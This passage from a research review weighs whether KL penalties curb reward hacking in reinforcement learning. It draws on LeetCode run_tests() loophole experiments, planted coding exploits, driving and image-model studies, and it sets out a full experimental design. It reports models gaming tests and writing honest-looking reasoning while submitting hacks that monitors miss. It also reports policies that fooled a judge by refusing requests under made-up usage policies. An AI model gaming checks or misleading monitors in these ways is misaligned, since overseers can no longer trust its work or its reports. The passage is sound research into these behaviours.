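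Cornelisse and colleagues used a single penalty weight, 0.075, so their results do not show what range of weights would work. *SPACeR* (2025) anchored self-play to a much larger pretrained driving model and also produced more realistic driving than earlier self-play had. However, Cornelisse and colleagues point out that *SPACeR*'s training scenes included replays of real pedestrians and cyclists, which makes it hard to credit the anchor alone for the added realism.

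### What the driving measures can distinguish

Goal-reaching and collisions with copies of itself test whether a policy can drive at all. If an unanchored policy does well on both but hits replayed human cars, it has not lost its general driving skill, but it may have lost a narrower skill, such as yielding at a junction, or never learned it. Collisions with replayed cars are an imperfect measure because those cars do not react, and some drive into the policy's car from behind. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore separately counted the collisions that the policy caused.

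Measures of human-likeness cannot distinguish gaming the reward from forgetting, because a policy that rushes to earn more reward and one that has forgotten how people drive will both deviate from human trajectories. Cornelisse and colleagues found that the anchor reduced the average error along the direction of travel from 13.3 metres to 5.6, but almost any effective anchor to human driving would do this, because the penalty directly rewards human-like actions.

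Cornelisse and colleagues describe an earlier project, GIGAFLOW, that produced naturalistic self-play driving without human data, using nine individually tuned reward terms and random variation in the training conditions. If a better reward can produce much the same behaviour, the anchor may be compensating for what a simple reward leaves out.

A more direct test would start every policy from the same human imitator, so that each had a skill to lose. The imitator trained on 30 hours of data would be the best choice because it completed 67% of its trips safely. One pair of policies, with and without the anchor, would train on the usual discounted reward. Another pair would earn the same reward whenever they arrived, as long as it was no later than the human driver, which would remove the incentive to rush. If the anchor reduced collisions only in the first pair, it probably works by restraining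 haste. If it reduced collisions equally in both pairs, preserved driving skill or steadier training would be a better explanation. The experimenters could then test yielding and merging separately to see whether the unanchored policies had lost either skill.

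## Which published experiments meet the standards, and what a complete one needs

A convincing test of the two explanations needs an exploit whose use can be counted, an otherwise identical arm where the exploit earns no reward, and runs with and without the KL penalty in both arms. It also needs each policy's KL divergence from the reference model, a true reward that training never optimises, a separate test of skill, a retention method other than KL, and enough random seeds to distinguish an effect from chance. A few recent experiments come closer to this standard than most of those described so far, because they vary the KL penalty while the policy can exploit its reward.

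### A KL penalty in the LeetCode environment

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B in the LeetCode environment of *Steering RL Training*, with the run_tests() loophole open. Some runs had no KL penalty, some had an ordinary one with a weight of 0.05, and some used a variant called persona-preserving regularisation. This variant rewards answers written under a system prompt that casts the model as a programmer, but applies the KL penalty to answers written under the model's default prompt.

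The table gives results under the programmer prompt, with standard deviations across runs.

| Training | Gaming rate (all responses) | Accuracy on the real tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| No penalty | 49.8 ± 7.8% | 45.4 ± 6.3% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 40.7 ± 1.8% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt | 0.2 ± 0.4% | 44.2 ± 3.8% |

A response counts as gaming only if its solution is wrong, so the two columns don't overlap. Without a penalty, they add up to about 95% of responses. The other 5% are ordinary failures, down from 62% for the starting model, so gaming replaced ordinary failures rather than correct solutions.

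Preserving skills is a poor explanation for the fall in gaming from 49.8% to zero, because the policy trained without the KL penalty solved at least as many problems as the starting model. It showed no loss of skill that the penalty could have prevented. Gains on some problems could have offset losses on others in the average, but those losses would have to be very large to account for nearly 50 percentage points of gaming.

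It is less clear whether the penalty acted on the exploit or just kept the policy from changing much. The anchored policy ended only 2.7 points above the starting model, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked "largely by preventing useful policy change". The experiment has no closed arm or comparison at matched KL, so an early checkpoint from an unpenalised run might look just as good.

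The penalty was also too weak to make the exploit unattractive at the exact optimum. On a problem the model cannot solve, the crossing point for this environment is roughly β = 0.43 by the earlier estimate, more than eight times the weight used here. The penalty probably delayed the exploit past the end of training without removing the incentive to use it, and a longer run might have ended in gaming. Beigi, Jin and colleagues saw a milder version of the same trade-off between gaming and accuracy in their coding experiment.

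The variant stopped the gaming and kept most of the learning, so it looks better than the ordinary penalty, but its 3.5-point lead in accuracy is within the variation between runs. It also discourages new behaviour on closely related prompts, so it is still an anchor and cannot serve as a retention control.

In a supervised experiment in the same paper, Qwen3-4B was trained on examples of reward hacking and then hacked in about 69% of held-out coding tasks, whatever the system prompt. Adding a KL penalty under the default prompt cut the rate under other prompts to 10.7%, but the rate under the training prompt was 74.2%. Replaying the starting model's own answers gave similar rates, 9.2% and 85.1% respectively. So an anchor on neighbouring prompts does not block a behaviour that the training data demonstrates. In reinforcement learning, the policy first has to discover the exploit, which gives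 an anchor more chance to help.

### Anchors that did not stop gaming

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) found much less protection. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, were using open models to replicate an Anthropic study in which models that learned to hack coding environments also misbehaved elsewhere. Their environment had three planted exploits, such as ending the program before a test could fail. The system prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them.

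They trained four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four learned to hack under most of these settings. In a wider sweep with one Olmo model, with β up to 0.1, a weaker penalty led to faster and more consistent hacking. In a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom ran three seeds of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with and without the penalty. The model learned to hack either way.

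According to the follow-up, the models could solve fewer than 2% of the training problems. They had almost no honest skill on this task to lose, so better-preserved skill cannot explain why they learned to hack more slowly under a stronger penalty. The penalty must have slowed the learning of the exploit itself. It usually failed to prevent hacking, which is consistent with the exact optimum, where a weak penalty has almost no effect on problems that the model cannot solve.

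A weight of 0.05 may have been enough for Zhao and colleagues because their model almost never tried the loophole at the start. Their prompt did not explain the loophole, and a model that has just read a description of three exploits is likely to find one sooner.

Golechha and colleagues also trained models with the exploits disabled. When the prompt described the exploits, they did this only with a KL penalty (β = 0.02), so that setting has no closed run without one. In a second setting, the models learned about the exploits from synthetic documents instead, and neither the open nor the closed runs had a KL penalty. So neither setting fills all four cells of the two-by-two design. Golechha and colleagues used the closed runs to compare misbehaviour on other tasks, not coding skill.

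They also found that models trained with the KL penalty more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem and then submitted a hack. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would miss more gaming in runs with the penalty and so overstate the penalty's benefit. Experimenters should count exploits in the submitted code.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested KL anchoring in simulated rule systems, where a policy gains points for some outcomes and loses them for others, such as a suspended account. KL anchoring changed the policy's optimisation "only marginally", as did encouraging varied output and periodically resetting the small set of added weights that training adjusts. The policy kept adapting towards whatever loopholes still earned points.

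### Image quality with and without an anchor

In their work on image generators, He and colleagues compared ordinary training with and without a KL penalty before testing their own selective penalty. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on two tasks: drawing legible text, scored by a text-recognition program, and following prompts about the number, colour and position of objects, scored with the GenEval benchmark. They then graded the images with models that these runs had not trained against, such as HPSv3, which predicts human preferences.

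| Training | Score on rewarded task | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text, β = 0 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Text, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Objects, before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Objects, β = 0 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Objects, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |

The anchor prevented all of the measured decline in image quality. It also reduced the gain in the rewarded score by about 18% on the text task and 42% on the object task.

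The quality scores cannot show whether the anchor preserved skill or suppressed a reward exploit. Unanchored training produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. The model may have let quality drop because the reward ignored it, or it may have lost some of its ability to draw sharp images. One result looks more like lost skill. Training on text without the anchor lowered the score on GenEval, which was not part of the reward, from 0.63 to 0.57, whereas the anchored model scored 0.64. Even this is uncertain, because blur could also lower the score by making objects harder for GenEval's detector to recognise.

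In a counting task, the KL penalty mainly held back learning. He et al. trained a model to draw one to nine objects, then tested it on ten, a number it had never practised. Accuracy on the practised numbers was 77% without a penalty, 56% at β = 0.01 and 41% at β = 0.04. Accuracy on ten objects was 28%, 27% and 9%, respectively. Before this training, the model drew ten objects correctly only 1% of the time, so it was learning a real skill from the reward, and the penalty at β = 0.04 suppressed much of that learning.

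### The scores

The table shows how the main studies score against the standards. "Closed arm" shows which half of the closed column a study contains, if it does not contain both. The row for Ackermann and colleagues covers their experiment on grade-school maths. A dash marks an unscored seed count.

| Study | Known exploit | Closed arm | Anchor varied | Matched KL | Held-out true reward | Separate skill test | Other retention method | Seeds |
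|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues | Partly | Yes | On or off | No | Yes | No | No | 3 (0.5B) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | No | On or off | No | Yes | No | No | Several |
| Golechha and colleagues | Yes | One half in each of two settings | Yes | Reported only | No | No | No | Up to 3 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Yes | Unanchored only | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 5 |
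| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 10 |
| Gao and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | – |
| He and colleagues | Partly | No | Yes | Reported only | Partly | Partly | No | – |
| *Steering RL Training* | Yes | Unanchored only | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | 3 |
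| Zhang | Yes | Unanchored only | No | No | Yes | No | No | 5 |
| *Countdown-Code* | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No | – |
| Ouyang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Wołczyk and colleagues | None | Closed only | On or off | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | – |
| Shen and colleagues | None | Closed only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

Only Ackermann and colleagues filled all four cells of the two-by-two design in a single setting, but they did not count how often the policy fooled the judge. Zhao and colleagues found the clearest fall in counted gaming, but they had no closed arm to show how much harm the penalty does when there is nothing to exploit. Golechha and colleagues covered several models and penalty strengths but did not test whether coding skill survived. The simulations of Laidlaw and colleagues have exact true rewards and a wide range of penalties.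 Their main gap is the lack of an anchored policy trained on the true reward. Li and colleagues can calculate every probability over ten seeds, but only for a tiny network with two-digit answers.

Gao and colleagues measured true reward against KL for each penalty strength, which is still the best test of whether a KL penalty beats early stopping, but they didn't count exploits. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* tried five penalty strengths, but its held-out judge can itself be exploited. Other policies in the same paper earned high scores from that judge by refusing a request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. He and colleagues graded images on many unrewarded measures, but none of them cleanly separates an exploit from a lost ability.

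*Steering RL Training* labels each exploit precisely in both arms but does not vary the KL penalty. Zhang's preregistered comparison is the most careful, but it has no anchored runs. *Countdown-Code* separates proxy from true reward exactly, but it does not report a comparison of KL strengths, and some of its runs penalise hacks directly, which partly closes the exploit.

Among the studies of skill retention, Ouyang and colleagues varied both a KL penalty and replay but did not measure reward exploitation. Wołczyk and colleagues tested skill loss most directly, but their games had no exploit to study. Shen and colleagues compared replay with a KL penalty on language models, but they used weak penalties and did not plant an exploit.

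None of the studies examined counts exploits and also includes a retention method other than KL, because the studies with such a method have no exploit to count. None can therefore show how much of a fall in gaming comes from preserved skill.

### What large training runs chose

Developers of large models differ on whether to use a KL term. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams removed it, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilize training. They describe the removal as part of a general trend in training on checkable answers, meant to let the policy move further from its starting model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* left the term out by default because it did not improve performance. Golechha and colleagues point out that the choice is not public for most proprietary models.

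None of these choices tests the two explanations. GLM-4.5, Olmo and Kimi differ in their models, data, rewards and training methods, so any difference in how often they game the reward could have many causes. The teams justify their choices by freedom to learn, stability and performance, not by a measured change in gaming or in old skills. Teams also tend to drop the KL penalty where a rule checks the answer and they expect less gaming. A low rate of gaming in those runs is not evidence about training with a reward model or a judge.

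A developer who uses the training score to decide whether to keep the KL penalty will also be biased against it. In the image experiments, the model trained without the penalty scored 0.94 on the rewarded object task, and the model trained with it scored 0.81. Someone who saw only those scores would drop the penalty and miss the fall in image quality.

### A complete experiment

The LeetCode environment is a good place for a complete test, because the exploit is rare at the start, a program can detect it, and models trained without an anchor reliably learn it. The experimenters would train Qwen3-4B both with the exploit available and with it closed, using four methods in each case: no anchor, a KL anchor, replay, and early stopping at matched KL. Five seeds for each of the eight combinations make 40 runs.

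A 200-step run in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours on four H200 GPUs, so 40 runs would need 480 GPU-hours. The paper's slightly longer runs with extra monitoring cost about $60 each on five GPUs. At the same price per GPU-hour, the 40 runs would cost about $1,650. If replay doubled the training time, as it did for InstructGPT, the ten replay runs would need another 120 GPU-hours.

**Closing the exploit.** The closed arm in *Steering RL Training* removed the loophole, but its prompt also did not mention an evaluation function. The two arms therefore differed in their instructions as well as in what earned reward. In a complete experiment, both prompts should name run_tests(), and the closed grader should run the real tests regardless of any functions the response defines. In both arms, the experimenters should count attempts to replace run_tests(). When *Steering RL Training*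 penalised hacks using perfect labels, the resulting models outperformed those from the closed arm. One suggested reason is that something like tampering went undetected in the closed arm.

If the KL penalty is so strong that the policy barely learns, it will reduce reward exploitation simply by limiting learning in general. Experimenters should therefore try several values of the penalty coefficient β in short pilot runs with the exploit closed. They could then choose the largest value that keeps, say, three quarters of the accuracy gained without a penalty. Because the policy can't use the exploit in these pilots, experimenters can't pick the β that happens to give the best result on exploitation.

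The anchored policy must also be able to move far enough from the reference to game the reward. If the reference tampers in 0.09% of its responses, a policy that tampers in half of its responses must be at least 2.8 nats away. If the anchored policies end at 2 nats, the early-stopped ones will be held to the same distance, and neither group can reach that rate. An experiment whose β passes the accuracy test but keeps the policy this close can show that staying near the reference prevents gaming, but not that the anchor does anything more.

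**Early stopping.** The early-stopped runs have no penalty and end when their KL reaches the average of the anchored runs in the same arm. Ackermann and colleagues have some evidence that an anchor does more than early stopping. They trained chatbots against a reward model and chose each run's stopping point by its win rate. A 3-billion-parameter model won 52.8% of comparisons with a KL penalty and 44.2% without one. But they did not match the runs on KL, and searching over penalty strengths gave the anchored method more chances to do well.

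**Replay.** The replay runs should match the anchored runs on programming skill when the exploit is closed. Since the experimenters lack Qwen's pretraining text, they could replay the starting model's answers to unrelated programming questions. A second version could use an Olmo model and replay its real pretraining text, which its developers have published.

**Measurements.** At regular checkpoints, the experimenters would record the gaming rate, the tampering rate, accuracy on the real tests, response length and KL. At the end, they would test each policy on separate programming problems, with and without a few honest demonstrations. A larger test set would help, because the environment's has only 113 problems. At an accuracy near 20%, the 95% margin of error is up to 7 percentage points, even with many samples per problem.

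### Counting runs instead of averaging them

Most runs in *Steering RL Training* either stayed almost free of gaming or broke out to a gaming rate of 40–60%, so an average over runs may not describe any of them. With one imperfect monitor, for example, the gaming rate averaged 15% over three runs, but only one of them had broken out. It is therefore better to report how many runs broke out, counting a run if gamed responses outnumber correct ones at any checkpoint. Checking only the final checkpoint could miss a breakout, since Golechha and colleagues saw one run learn to hack and then lose the behaviour.

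If every unanchored run breaks out and no anchored run does, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10 with three seeds per arm, 0.029 with four and 0.008 with five. Three seeds per arm, a common number in this literature, therefore cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold even with a perfect result. With five, a single exception raises the p-value to 0.048, and two exceptions in the same arm raise it to 0.17.

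The plan's three main comparisons test the KL anchor against no anchor, replay and early stopping, so the threshold for each is 0.05 divided by three, or 0.017. Complete separation would pass that test, but a split with one exception would not. Complete separation is a realistic hope because all ten of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs on the standard problems ended in hacking.

A run that has not started using the exploit by step 200 may be slow. The experimenters should continue such runs in the open arm to step 400, except the early-stopped ones. If the anchored runs start using the exploit between steps 200 and 400, the anchor delayed it but did not prevent it.

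Accuracy needs a different analysis, one that tests the interaction between the anchor and the exploit. In Zhao and colleagues' results, accuracy varied between runs by 6.3 points without a penalty and 1.8 with one. If the closed runs vary by about 2 points, five seeds per cell would leave an uncertainty of about 7 points either way in the estimated interaction. The experiment could confirm an interaction as large as the 54 points in the grade-school maths results, but not one of 5 points.

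### Deciding in advance what would count

The experimenters should publish their predictions before training. The table gives the number of runs that break out with the exploit open, and what each explanation predicts about skill with the exploit closed.

| Explanation | No anchor | KL anchor | Replay | Early stopping | Skill with the exploit closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 if skill is lost by then, otherwise 0 | Falls without an anchor, survives with KL or replay |
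| Suppression | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Survives in every cell |
| Both | 5 | 0 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 | Falls somewhat without an anchor |
| Less movement | 5 | 0 | 5 if KL stays high | 0 | Similar with KL and early stopping |

Five seeds are too few to confirm that both mechanisms matter. If three of five replay runs broke out, the result would not differ significantly from either five or none. The plan should therefore add five seeds to each of the three open cells (no anchor, KL anchor and replay) if the replay result is split. That means 15 more runs, or 180 GPU-hours. If five of the ten replay runs then broke out, compared with all ten unanchored runs and none of the KL-anchored runs, each difference from replay would have a p-value of 0.033. The plan should also set a stricter significance threshold for the extension, because testing a second time raises the chance of a false positive.

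This environment may be poorly suited to detecting retention, because Zhao and colleagues' unpenalised policy showed no overall loss of skill. If the pilot runs show none either, a result in favour of suppression would be weak evidence about training that does erode skills. The experimenters could put a skill at risk by withholding one kind of problem, such as graph problems, for the first half of training. The policy might forget how to solve them before they return, as the game-playing agents forgot their later rooms. If it then games these problems more than a policy trained with an anchor or replay does, and can no longer solve them when the exploit is closed, forgetting would be a likely cause of the gaming.
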